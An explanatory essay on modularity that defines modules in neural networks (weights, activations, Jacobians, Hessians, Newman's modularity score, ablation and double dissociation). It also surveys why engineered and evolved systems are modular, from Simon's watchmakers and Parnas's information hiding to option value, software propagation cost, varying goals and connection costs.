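# Modularity as a design principle, and how to define a module in a neural network

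## Modules, units and functions: the terms needed

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts, called modules, that do distinct jobs and depend little on one another. A car engine has many modules, such as the fuel pump, alternator and water pump. Each has a known job, and a mechanic can replace the alternator without touching the fuel pump. In a trained image classifier, an artificial neural network that sorts pictures by what they show, nobody assigned jobs to the parts. Its makers chose an overall layout and a training procedure, which then adjusted thousands or even billions of numbers until the network's answers were mostly right. The network may still contain modules, but anyone looking for them must first decide what counts as one.

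Researchers have not agreed on what a module is. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, compare modularity to beauty in art, which everyone thinks is important but nobody can define. Part of the difficulty is that people use "module" in two senses. Some mean a group of elements with strong connections inside the group and weak connections to everything else. Others mean a group that does one job. In an engine, a group that fits one definition often fits the other, but not always. A single belt may drive both the alternator and the water pump, although generating electricity and moving coolant are unrelated jobs. The spark plugs all do the same job but are not directly connected to one another.

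Structural modularity is the degree to which a network splits into groups with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. Functional modularity is the degree to which different parts of a network do different jobs, however they are connected. It is harder to define exactly. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, borrow four properties from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of the mind. A module carries out only part of a larger function, it responds only to certain kinds of input, damage to it leaves the other modules working, and it has limited access to information outside itself. A group of units could have one of these properties and lack another. For example, it might respond only to the loops in handwritten digits, but if every other group relied on its output, damage to it would disrupt them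 all.

### Units, layers and training

*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) uses small networks that classify images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The input is 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. It passes through two layers of 64 units each, called "hidden" layers because they lie between input and output. The output is ten numbers, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the network's answer is the digit with the largest number.

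A unit, also called a neuron, is one element of a hidden layer, and it outputs a single number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each number arriving from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function $f$:

$$h_i = f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $x_j$ is the $j$th incoming number, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them and $b_i$ is the bias. In the networks of Lange and colleagues, $f$ keeps positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Other networks use a function that maps every sum to a value between −1 and 1. A weight close to zero means hardly any connection. In recurrent networks, units also receive the activations of their own layer from the previous time step, so signals can circulate.

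The digit classifier is fully connected, so every unit takes input from everything in the previous layer. This gives it 784 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 10 = 54,912 weights, with no missing connections to mark where one module ends and another begins. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every image. Work on structural modularity mostly starts from the weights, and work on functional modularity mostly from the activations.

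Training begins with random weights. The network processes some images whose correct labels are known, and a formula turns its errors into one number, the loss, which is low when the answers are good. The training program calculates whether a small increase or a small decrease in each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because an ordinary loss depends only on the answers, two networks with quite different internal organisation can reach the same loss, and the procedure does not require modules.

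Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step, so that no unit comes to depend on any particular other unit. All units are used again after training. Pruning permanently removes weights or whole units, usually those that seem to matter least, such as weights close to zero. Engineers prune a network to make it smaller or faster, and often train it a little more afterwards to recover lost performance.

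### How one unit affects another

A derivative measures how much one quantity changes for each small change in another. If raising the brightness of a pixel by 0.01 raises the activation of a unit by 0.03, the derivative of that unit with respect to that pixel is 3. The Jacobian is the table of all such derivatives between one set of numbers and another:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j}$$

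For the first hidden layer of the digit classifier, the Jacobian is a table with 64 rows, one for each unit, and 784 columns, one for each pixel. Researchers can also compute a Jacobian for the second hidden layer with respect to the first, or for the ten outputs with respect to either. The derivative of a first-layer unit with respect to a pixel equals the weight between them if the unit is active, and zero if the unit's sum is below zero. The Jacobian can therefore differ from image to image even though the weights do not.

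Two units in the same layer of such a network never feed each other, so the derivative of one with respect to the other is simply zero. They may still depend on each other in their effect on the result, and this takes a second derivative to express. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}$$

where $L$ is the loss. In words, $H_{ij}$ measures how much the influence of unit $i$ on the loss changes when the activation of unit $j$ changes. Suppose that the loss were just $L = h_1 h_2 + h_3$. A small change in unit 1 then matters in proportion to the activation of unit 2, and $H_{12} = 1$. A small change in unit 3 matters equally whatever units 1 and 2 are doing, so $H_{13}$ and $H_{23}$ are both zero. Machine-learning researchers normally take the Hessian with respect to the weights. Lange and colleagues take it with respect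 to activations, following the roboticist Hod Lipson's suggestion that second derivatives can show how far a function is localised in one part of a system.

### Graphs, clusters and the modularity score

A graph is a set of points, called nodes or vertices, with lines between them, called edges. Edges can have weights that record how strong each link is. Newman's *Analysis of weighted networks* gives the example of sixteen rhesus monkeys. Each monkey is a node, and the weight of an edge is the number of times the two monkeys groomed each other, from 1 to 49. A cluster is a group of nodes with heavy edges among its members and light edges to the rest. Newman found a cluster of females and a cluster made up mainly of males, with two males outside both.

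In a neural network, the nodes are units, and the researcher has to choose what the edges represent. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), a study of recurrent networks, uses the weights between units to score structural modularity and the correlations between their activities to score functional modularity. The functional score needs some care, since units that are active together do not necessarily do the same job. Newman's method assumes that a heavier edge means a closer tie or greater similarity, which is not true of every quantity that could be used as an edge weight. Newman gives the example of air traffic between Los Angeles and Tokyo, which is heavy even though the cities are neither near each other nor alike. The method also requires that edge weights not be negative. Weights and correlations in a neural network often are,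 and one remedy is to use their absolute values.

Given a graph, it might seem enough to look for the division that cuts the fewest edges. That fails at once, as Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains: putting every node into one group cuts no edges at all. Forbid that answer, and the best division will often split off a single node. A good division is one with fewer edges between groups than chance would produce, and the modularity score, written $Q$, puts a number on this. It is the share of edge weight that falls inside groups, minus the share expected by chance:

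$$Q = \sum_{\substack{i,\,j\ \text{in the}\\ \text{same group}}} \left( \frac{A_{ij}}{W} - \frac{k_i}{W}\cdot\frac{k_j}{W} \right)$$

$A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total weight of the edges at node $i$, and $W$ is the sum of these totals over all nodes. The sum in the formula counts each pair of nodes in a shared group twice, once in each order, and also pairs each node with itself. The product of $k_i/W$ and $k_j/W$ comes from the null model, a random baseline for how much grouping would appear by chance. The null model used here keeps every node's total but joins nodes at random.

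In an example with four units, units 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.8, as do units 3 and 4, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. The six pairs have a total similarity of 0.8 + 0.8 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.0. If the groups are {1,2} and {3,4}, the similarity inside them is 1.6, or 0.8 of the total. The chance term is the share expected if every edge were cut in the middle and the loose ends were rejoined at random. Each unit's similarities add up to 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.0, so each unit has a quarter of the loose ends. An end from unit 1 is therefore equally likely to meet an end from any of the four units (the formula lets a unit meet itself), and two of the four are in its own group. This makes the expected share 0.5, and $Q$ = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Other groupings of the same four units give a lower $Q$.

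| Grouping | Share inside groups | Share expected by chance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| {1,2}, {3} and {4} | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| All four together | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} and {4} | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

Newman says a score of 0.3 or more usually indicates a good division, but the highest possible score depends on the number of groups. For $g$ groups of equal size it is 1 − 1/$g$, so two equal groups can never score above 0.5, even with no links between them.

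Four units can be grouped in only 15 ways, few enough to try one by one. A layer of 64 units has far too many possible groupings for that, so researchers use approximate search methods and report the highest $Q$ they find. However, such a search can find a high $Q$ even in random graphs.

### Ablation and double dissociation

A cluster in a graph of similarities is only a pattern of association. Béna and Goodman cite a comparison by the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, in which someone reads a car's speed from an image of its speedometer but learns little about what moves the car. Disconnecting the speedometer would not change the car's speed. To find out what a part contributes, researchers interfere with it.

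Ablation is switching off or replacing the activity of chosen units, or combinations of units, to see what the network can no longer do. The simplest version sets their activations to zero and leaves everything else unchanged. Ablation resembles dropout and pruning in its mechanics, but its purpose is diagnosis. The experimenter picks the units deliberately, measures the loss of performance on each task, and can then restore the network. Many authors call it a lesion, after the brain injuries from which neurologists have inferred what brain regions do. As *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* explains, a lesion shows that a function needs the damaged element, whereas a correlation cannot separate a cause from something that merely varies with it.

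A lesion that impairs only one ability may not mean that the brain has a separate system for it. Some people with brain damage can no longer recognise faces but can still recognise other kinds of object, a condition called prosopagnosia. *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* lists several such patients. Faces all share the same basic features, so they may just be very difficult objects to recognise, and partial damage to a single general-purpose system would impair the hardest task first.

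The reverse case weakens this objection. Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann (1997), in *What is special about face recognition?*, examined a man known as CK, who had trouble recognising objects and reading after a head injury but recognised faces normally. If faces were only difficult objects, someone who had trouble recognising objects should have trouble with faces too. The two kinds of patient together form a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms job A and spares job B, while removing part B does the reverse. A difference in difficulty could explain either result alone, but not both.

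Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call double dissociation the gold standard for modularity in neuroscience and apply the same test to artificial networks. A double dissociation is strong evidence but open to dispute, partly because one half may be better supported than the other. Robotham and Starrfelt (2017), in *Face and Word Recognition Can Be Selectively Affected by Brain Injury*, reviewed the similar case of faces and reading. They found convincing evidence that people can lose face recognition but still be able to read, and weaker evidence for the opposite pattern. They conclude that the two abilities are at least partly independent, so they may still share some mechanisms. Béna and Goodman add that inferences from single injuries, including double dissociations, can be biased. Researchers also cannot choose a patient's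 injury, and the two halves usually come from different patients. In a neural network, an experimenter can ablate part A, restore it, and ablate part B, testing the same network on the same images each time.

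## 1962 to 2000: Why engineers build systems from modules

Herbert Simon, a social scientist who also helped found artificial intelligence research, made the best-known argument for building things from parts in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He noticed that business firms, organisms, molecules and even books consist of parts that themselves consist of smaller parts. He called this arrangement a hierarchy, whether or not any part controls another. His explanation of why it is so common begins with a story about two watchmakers.

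### Hora and Tempus

Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them with phone calls. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora first builds blocks of ten parts that hold together on their own. He then joins ten blocks into a larger block, and ten of those into a watch. He therefore completes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies of ten pieces each, and when the phone interrupts him, he loses only his work on the current assembly.

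Suppose that the phone rings with probability $p$ while a watchmaker is adding any one piece. Let $E_n$ be the average number of steps needed to join $n$ pieces, including the steps that come to nothing. The watchmaker must first join $n-1$ pieces and then take one more step. With probability $p$ the phone rings during that step, and the whole job begins again:

$$E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + p\,E_n \quad\Rightarrow\quad E_n = \frac{(1-p)^{-n} - 1}{p}$$

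If there is a 1% chance of a call each time a piece is added, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs 10.6 steps for each assembly, or about 1,170 for all 111, so he works nearly 2,000 times as fast.

| | Tempus | Hora |
|---|---|---|
| Assemblies per watch | 1 | 111 |
| Attempts per finished assembly | about 23,200 | 1.1 |
| Average steps per attempt | 100 | 9.6 |
| Steps per watch | about 2.3 million | about 1,170 |

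Simon himself estimated that Hora would be about 4,000 times faster. He counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts, roughly the number Hora loses when the phone interrupts him. But nine in ten attempts succeed and take all ten steps, so the true average is 9.6 steps. Correcting this halves Hora's advantage, but the error matters little because Simon warned against taking the number seriously.

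The advantage depends far more on how often the phone rings. With one call per 1,000 pieces, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,120. With one call per 10,000 pieces, Tempus is faster, needing 1,050 steps to Hora's 1,110, because Hora has to join his blocks together as well as build them.

The story also depends on a block of ten parts holding together. Hora designed his watches that way, but some objects do not allow it. A stone arch stands only when the last stone is in place, and until then the builder has to prop it up with a temporary frame. Simon therefore concluded only that complex systems arise much faster if there are stable intermediate forms than if there are none. He meant this to cover biological evolution too, where nobody designs the blocks. His argument gives a reason to expect that complex systems with stable parts will appear before those without them, but no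 reason to expect that stable parts are available in any particular case.

Another of Simon's examples makes the condition clearer. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs only about 500, because he can find out that one dial is right while others are still wrong.

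### Near-decomposability

Stable blocks explain only how a system might come together. Simon used the strength of interactions to explain what makes a block a distinct part of the finished system. His example, from earlier work with the economist Albert Ando, is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly.

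Take two rooms with two cubicles each, where only cubicles 2 and 3 share a wall between the rooms. The rates at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles, per degree of difference, might be:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 100 & 0 & 0 \\ 100 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 100 \\ 0 & 0 & 100 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The large numbers form two square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and every number outside them is small or zero. If the small numbers were zero too, the building would decompose into two unrelated systems. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable.

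Suppose the four cubicles start at 30, 20, 12 and 8 degrees. Soon the first room is close to 25 degrees throughout and the second close to 10. Much later, both settle at 17.5. With these rates, a temperature difference inside a room shrinks about 200 times as fast as the difference between the rooms. In the short run, each room therefore behaves almost as if the other did not exist. In the long run, the rooms affect each other only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what will happen. Simon and Ando proved that near-decomposability has these consequences in general.

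The analyst chooses how small the numbers outside the blocks must be. Simon remarks that very few systems meet a strict limit. Some parts may also fit into no block. Simon found that industries in an economy form reasonable blocks, but consumers buy from nearly all of them, so he had to treat consumption as a special case.

Near-decomposability is an early version of the structural modularity that later authors measure. The two rooms in the example have no specified function, and they would be just as distinct if both had the same one.

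### Hiding decisions that may change

By 1970 programmers routinely divided large programs into modules so that several people could work on them at once. Textbooks praised the practice but usually did not explain where to draw the boundaries. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways of dividing the same program.

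The program indexes lines of text, such as book titles, so that a reader can find a title under any of its words. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end and keeps every version, so *War and Peace* also appears as "and Peace War" and "Peace War and". It then lists the versions of all the lines in alphabetical order.

Parnas thought most programmers would make each step of the work a module. One module reads the lines into memory, another prepares a table of the shifted versions, a third sorts the table, a fourth prints the result, and a fifth runs the others in the right order. Each module works directly on the tables that earlier modules left in memory, so its programmer must know exactly how those tables are laid out.

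In Parnas's alternative, a line-storage module holds the text, and only that module accesses it directly. Other modules call its functions, for example to get the third character of the second word in line 5. The shifting and sorting modules also provide functions and hide how they work. Parnas then listed five decisions that a programmer might want to change later and worked out which modules each change would affect.

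| Decision to change | Modules divided by step | Parnas's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory at once | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each word of memory | All | Line storage |
| Recording where shifted lines start instead of storing them in full | Shifting, sorting, printing | Shifting |
| Sorting everything in advance | Sorting, printing | Sorting |

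Parnas called his principle information hiding. The designer first lists the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then assigns each one to a single module. The module's interface, which is everything the rest of the program can rely on, should reveal as little as possible about how the module works. Parnas admitted that he had not fully managed this himself. The interface of his shifting module specified a fixed order for the shifted lines, which was unnecessary and ruled out some better designs.

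This is weak evidence. A good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, so it has none of the problems that make modules necessary in large projects. Parnas also says that he is relying only on his own judgement when he calls his version easier to understand. The table is more convincing, because anyone can follow the program and check which modules a change would affect.

Parnas's comparison also conflicts with Simon's criterion. In the version divided by step, control passes between modules only a few times, since each finishes its work before the next begins. In Parnas's version, almost every action uses the line-storage module, so the modules interact constantly. (This makes the program slower unless a special tool merges their code before it runs.) The version divided by step is therefore more modular if judged by how much its parts interact, even though a change spreads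 further through it. A module can exchange a lot with its surroundings and still be easy to replace if the exchange takes a simple and stable form.

Parnas adds that the two versions might be identical after assembly, so the computer would run exactly the same instructions. The boundaries would then exist only in the documents and source code that programmers read and edit. Someone who had only the running program could not tell which division its programmers had used. Researchers who study a trained neural network are in a similar position, except that there is no programmers' division to recover.

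### Modules as options

Parnas showed that modules make change easier, but he didn't estimate how much that is worth. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, then at Harvard Business School, tried to do so in *Design Rules* (2000), drawing on the history of the computer industry. Their main case was IBM's System/360, a family of computers from the 1960s. IBM had fixed in advance how processors, disk drives and other devices would connect, and other firms were soon selling their own drives for IBM machines. Baldwin and Clark call such advance decisions design rules. A new module that conforms to them can replace an old one without changes to the rest of the system.

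In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. It is valuable because its holder can wait and refuse a bad outcome. Suppose a firm redesigns a computer, and customers value the new processor at $30 more than the old one but the new disk drive at $40 less. If the new parts work only with each other, the new computer is worth $10 less than the old one, so the firm keeps the old one. If the parts are modules, the firm can combine the new processor with the old drive and sell a computer worth $30 more.

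The square-root argument generalises this example. Let a redesign of a whole system change its value by a random amount $X$, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The firm keeps the old design whenever $X$ is negative, so its expected gain is

$$E[\max(X,0)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

Now divide the system into $J$ equal modules and let the firm decide on each one separately. Baldwin and Clark assume that the division leaves the total variance unchanged at $\sigma^2$. If the modules' results are independent, each has variance $\sigma^2/J$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{J}$, and the expected gains add up to

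$$J \times 0.4\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{J}} = 0.4\,\sigma\sqrt{J}$$

Splitting a system into four modules therefore doubles the expected gain from a redesign, and splitting it into 25 multiplies the gain by five. The firm can do better by trying several new versions of each module and keeping the best. With two attempts, the expected gain per module rises from 0.4 to 0.68 standard deviations. In a thought experiment modelled on System/360, Baldwin and Clark found that a modular system could be worth 25 times as much as a comparable undivided one, or more.

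The result assumes, above all, that the modules turn out well or badly independently of one another. If they always did so together, choosing among them separately would gain nothing, and the total would stay at $0.4\,\sigma$ however many modules there were. The result also assumes that the value of the system is the sum of the values of its modules, which is false when a fast processor is useless without a fast drive. Finally, the firm must be able to test each module by itself, just as the thief needed a click from each dial.

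Dividing a system also costs money. Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, extend the model to values that change over time and include the cost of working out the design rules, which rises with the number of modules. If each module after the first cost $0.05\,\sigma$, the best number would be 16, and a system of more than 49 modules would be worth less than an undivided one. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, add that a module is worth more as an option if its $\sigma$ is high and experiments on it are cheap. Its value also depends on its "visibility", or how far the designers of other modules have to take account of it. Hardly anyone can measure $\sigma$, however, because most designs have no market price. An analyst can estimate it for a share from past prices. For designs, Gamba and Fusari suggest simulating the revenues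 and costs that determine a design's value, but those figures also involve guesswork.

A modular design may also perform worse than one whose parts fit each other closely. *Design Rules* is therefore best read as an account of why modules are worthwhile when the future is uncertain, when the parts can succeed or fail separately, and when the rules that join them take little work to write.

### Measuring modularity in Linux and Mozilla

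In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005) measured how modular two real products were, the Linux operating system and the Mozilla web browser. Neither Parnas nor the option model provides such a measurement. Volunteers around the world had written Linux, while Mozilla began as a commercial product of a single company, Netscape, which released the code to the public in 1998.

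The researchers drew up a table for each program, with a row and a column for every source file and a mark wherever one file depends on another. From this they calculated the propagation cost, the average share of files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of dependencies. If file A uses file B and B uses file C, a change to C may affect both A and B. The propagation cost was about 17% for the first public version of Mozilla and under 6% for Linux. Mozilla's developers then reorganised its code to make it more modular, and its propagation cost fell to under 3%.

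The comparison between the two programs is hard to interpret because an operating system and a browser do different things and might differ in structure whoever wrote them. Mozilla before and after its reorganisation is a better comparison, and it shows that developers can deliberately make a tightly connected program much more modular. But propagation cost measures only how far changes could spread, so a low value does not show that later changes were in fact easier. The same three researchers studied this in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution* and found that tightly coupled components were harder to maintain and extend.

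### Different benefits, different modules

Engineers credit modules with several benefits, and a part that offers one may not offer the rest. Hora's blocks make assembly robust, which only requires each block to hold together while the rest of the watch is unfinished. A block does not need its own function, so any ten neighbouring parts can form one if they stay in place.

Parnas, Baldwin and Clark were interested in modularity because it lets parts change independently. This requires that nothing outside a part rely on how the part works inside. Parnas's sorting module cannot stand alone as Hora's blocks can, because it needs stored lines to sort, but a programmer can replace its sorting method without changing anything else. Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, list parallel work as a further purpose. Parallel work requires much the same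 kind of boundary, but designers must settle it before work begins.

A reusable part must do something that other systems need, and it must fit their inputs and outputs. Parnas built a translator for a programming notation and divided it so that each part hid a design decision. The same division worked for both a compiler, which translates a whole program before it runs, and an interpreter, which runs it piece by piece, and many of the routines needed only slight changes. But a part can be easy to replace and still be useless in other systems, such as a dashboard moulded to fit one model of car.

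Finally, modules may let people understand a system one part at a time. This works if a short description of what a part does is enough to predict its effect on everything else. In Simon's building, for example, the average temperature of a room is enough. The part need not be stable on its own, easy to replace or useful anywhere else. Researchers who look for modules in trained networks mostly want this benefit.

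Simon acknowledged that if some complex systems are not modular, people may be unable to follow how they work and may largely fail to notice them. The systems that people understand would then look modular even if most systems were not. Simon thought his argument about stable blocks accounted for at least half of the apparent order in the world, and left open how much of the rest comes from the observer's limits.

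## From 1996: Why evolved systems are often modular

Organisms also seem to consist of modules, though nobody designed them. In 1995 researchers switched on a single gene, *eyeless*, in parts of fruit flies that do not normally grow eyes. The flies grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae, with corneas, bristles and pigment, and these eyes responded electrically to light. One genetic change had produced an entire eye with its parts in the right arrangement.

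In *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, Wagner and Altenberg (1996) start from this experiment and ask how organisms came to vary in such an orderly way. A gene is pleiotropic if it affects several traits. Wagner and Altenberg call an organism modular if most pleiotropic effects are among traits that serve the same function, such as the parts of the eye, and few are between traits that serve different functions. This resembles Parnas's test for software, which counted the modules that a change would affect. Because the definition concerns how organisms can vary, dissecting a single fly is not enough to measure modularity.

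Wagner and Altenberg cared about modularity because of evolvability, the capacity of random changes to produce an occasional improvement. Computer scientists had already found that some systems lack this capacity. In 1959 Friedberg tried to evolve computer programs by randomly altering their code and selecting among the results, but the alterations scrambled what the programs did, leaving no improvements to select. Koza succeeded in 1992 by exchanging whole branches of the programs' structure. Both used selection, but only Koza had written the programs in a form that random changes could improve. Wagner and Altenberg concluded that complex organisms can adapt step by step only if an improvement in one part does not usually spoil earlier improvements elsewhere.

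Hartwell, Hopfield, Leibler and colleagues (1999), in *From molecular to modular cell biology*, argued that cells also contain modules. They defined a module as a discrete part of the cell whose function is separable from those of other modules. A ribosome, which builds proteins, is separate because its reactions happen within one particle. The system that lets a yeast cell detect a possible mate has no such boundary, but it stays separate because its molecules bind to one another and to little else. Biologists have rebuilt protein synthesis from purified ingredients outside the cell. They have also moved the ion channels and pumps of nerve and muscle cells into other cells, which then produced electrical pulses. These experiments are better evidence of a module than a cluster in a graph, because they show that the part works away from its usual neighbours.

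Hartwell and colleagues add that one molecule may belong to different modules at different times. A method that puts every node into exactly one group, as the usual search for a high $Q$ does, cannot represent this. The National Academies' *What Are the Engineering Principles of Life?* lists modules at every scale from protein fragments to ecological communities. Some physical modules carry out a distinct function but others do not, and the report leaves open how far evolution aligns structure with function.

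### The benefits come too late

Natural selection depends on how well organisms survive and reproduce now, while evolvability helps only when circumstances change. Selection for evolvability is therefore indirect and may be too weak to explain why modules are so common. Wagner and Altenberg argue that because modularity concerns the mutations an organism's descendants might have, it can spread only along with something that selection already favours. The most common kind of selection, which keeps traits as they are, does not help explain modularity, because it favours suppressing the effects of all mutations, within modules as much as between them.

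They proposed that modules might form when selection pushes one trait in a new direction and holds the others in place. Any gene that weakens the link between the two kinds of trait then has an advantage. But the process was slow in their simulation of 100 genes. The variability of the selected trait rose over about 4,000 generations, while the trait itself moved 14 standard deviations. Sexual reproduction is also a problem, because a gene that makes useful mutations more likely has an advantage only if offspring inherit it together with those mutations, and sex keeps separating them.

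Computer simulations made modularity in nature harder to explain, because simulated evolution usually produces non-modular systems. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually perform better. Even a population that starts with a modular solution soon loses it, because there are so many possible connections between modules that at least one nearly always raises fitness.

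By 2007 biologists broadly agreed that organisms are modular, but disagreed about whether natural selection or biases in mutation had made them so. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* similarly divides the proposed explanations into those in which modularity itself brings an advantage and those in which it is a side effect of how evolution proceeds.

### Goals that share sub-goals

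In 2005 the systems biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon suggested that the simulations had left out the way tasks change in real environments. They evolved logic circuits and small neural networks, changing the task every 20 generations. A circuit might first have to compute "(x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)", where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The next task would replace the OR with AND. Both tasks need the same two XORs and differ only in how they combine them. Kashtan and Alon call such tasks modularly varying goals.

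*Facilitated Variation*, a follow-up study, describes how such circuits evolve. They consist of NAND gates, which output false only when both inputs are true, and a string of bits encodes the wiring. The program mutates these strings and selects the circuits that give the right answer for the largest share of possible inputs. With a fixed goal, the circuits were not modular, even though the goal could be divided into two XORs and an OR. So even when people can split a task into parts, an evolved solution may not have the same parts.

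*The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) recounts that Kashtan and Alon's circuits and networks became modular and evolved faster when the goals varied in this way. When the goals varied at random, no modularity appeared. After a switch from OR to AND, a circuit with separate XORs needs changes only in its last step, so it recovers within a few generations. Selection still acts only on present performance, but the goals change often enough for quick recovery to be an advantage.

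The analytic model mentioned above shows why modularity disappears again when the goal stops changing. It replaces the circuit with a table of connection strengths, $A$, that turns inputs $v$ into outputs. If $u$ is the desired output, the fitness is

$$F(A) = F_0 - \varepsilon\,\lVert A\rVert^2 - \lVert Av-u\rVert^2$$

where $F_0$ is a constant. The last term is the error, and $\lVert A\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared connection strengths, for which the organism pays a small price $\varepsilon$. Suppose that there are two inputs and two outputs, and consider two possible tables:

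$$A_{\text{modular}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{mixed}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both tables turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). The squared strengths add up to 2 for the modular table and only 1 for the mixed one, so if this goal is fixed, the penalty on connections favours the mixed table. Suppose the goal instead alternates with a second one, turning (1, −1) into (1, −1). The mixed table fails at this because it gives (0, 0). Only the modular table meets both goals exactly, so it is favoured if they alternate quickly enough. If the alternation stops, the penalty moves the table back towards the mixed one.

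Nature provides some support, as the metabolic networks of bacteria tend to be more modular in species whose environments change more often. This is only a correlation, and it does not show that those environments change by recombining the same sub-goals. The effect is also fragile in simulations. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that it appears only at certain rates of change and not in all types of network. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated gene networks faced alternating targets and did not become modular under any combination of settings, even when only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest.

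Kashtan and colleagues later varied the environment between places instead of over time. The circuits became highly fit, but they became modular only when some populations occasionally went extinct. Modular circuits could then adapt quickly to the freed niches. Modularity can therefore evolve without a regular schedule of changing goals, although new opportunities must still keep appearing.

### A price on connections

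In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested an explanation that does not require a changing environment. Building and maintaining connections takes resources, and sending signals along them takes energy and time. If selection favours networks with fewer or shorter connections, modules might appear as a by-product.

Clune and colleagues took their main task from Kashtan and Alon. A network receives input from an eight-pixel "retina", where certain patterns count as objects on the left four pixels and a slightly different set counts on the right four. The network must detect whether there is an object on both sides. They compared two selection regimes, running each 50 times with a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. In the first, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible patterns that a network classified correctly. In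 the second, it also depended on connection cost, but only in a random quarter of the comparisons, so that performance would count for more. Connection cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with the units placed to minimize it.

| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate groups | 0% | 56% |
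| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The higher $Q$ does not by itself show that the networks divided the work. Clune and colleagues found that networks with lower connection costs, which have few connections, tended to be more modular even among random networks that solved nothing. A connection cost also raised $Q$, though less, when the task was to decide whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which does not split into halves. The behavior of individual units is better evidence. In 39% of the runs with a connection cost, the final network contained one unit whose output perfectly matched the correct answer for the left side and another whose output did so for the right. No network evolved without a connection cost had such a pair.

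Clune and colleagues suggest that penalizing connections improved performance because networks with fewer connections have fewer settings to get right. They also searched for good networks at every combination of modularity and amount of wiring, and found perfect ones at almost every combination, including many with heavy wiring and low modularity. Selection for performance alone therefore does not push networks toward modularity. Penalizing connections does, because the good networks with the least wiring are modular.

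Modularity may not fully explain the large difference in the speed of adaptation. The networks with a penalty on connections were also smaller, which could help them adapt faster whether or not they were modular. To separate the two causes, an experimenter would have to compare modular and non-modular networks of the same size.

Clune and colleagues consider their explanation more general than varying goals because connection costs are widespread and apply even when the environment stays the same. The varying-goals explanation requires the environment to change in the right way and at the right speed. Combining the two causes produced more modularity than either alone. Connection costs might come first, since selection for evolvability cannot begin until a network is modular enough to adapt faster. After reading an early version of the paper, another group found the same effect of connection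 costs in simulated designs for computer chips.

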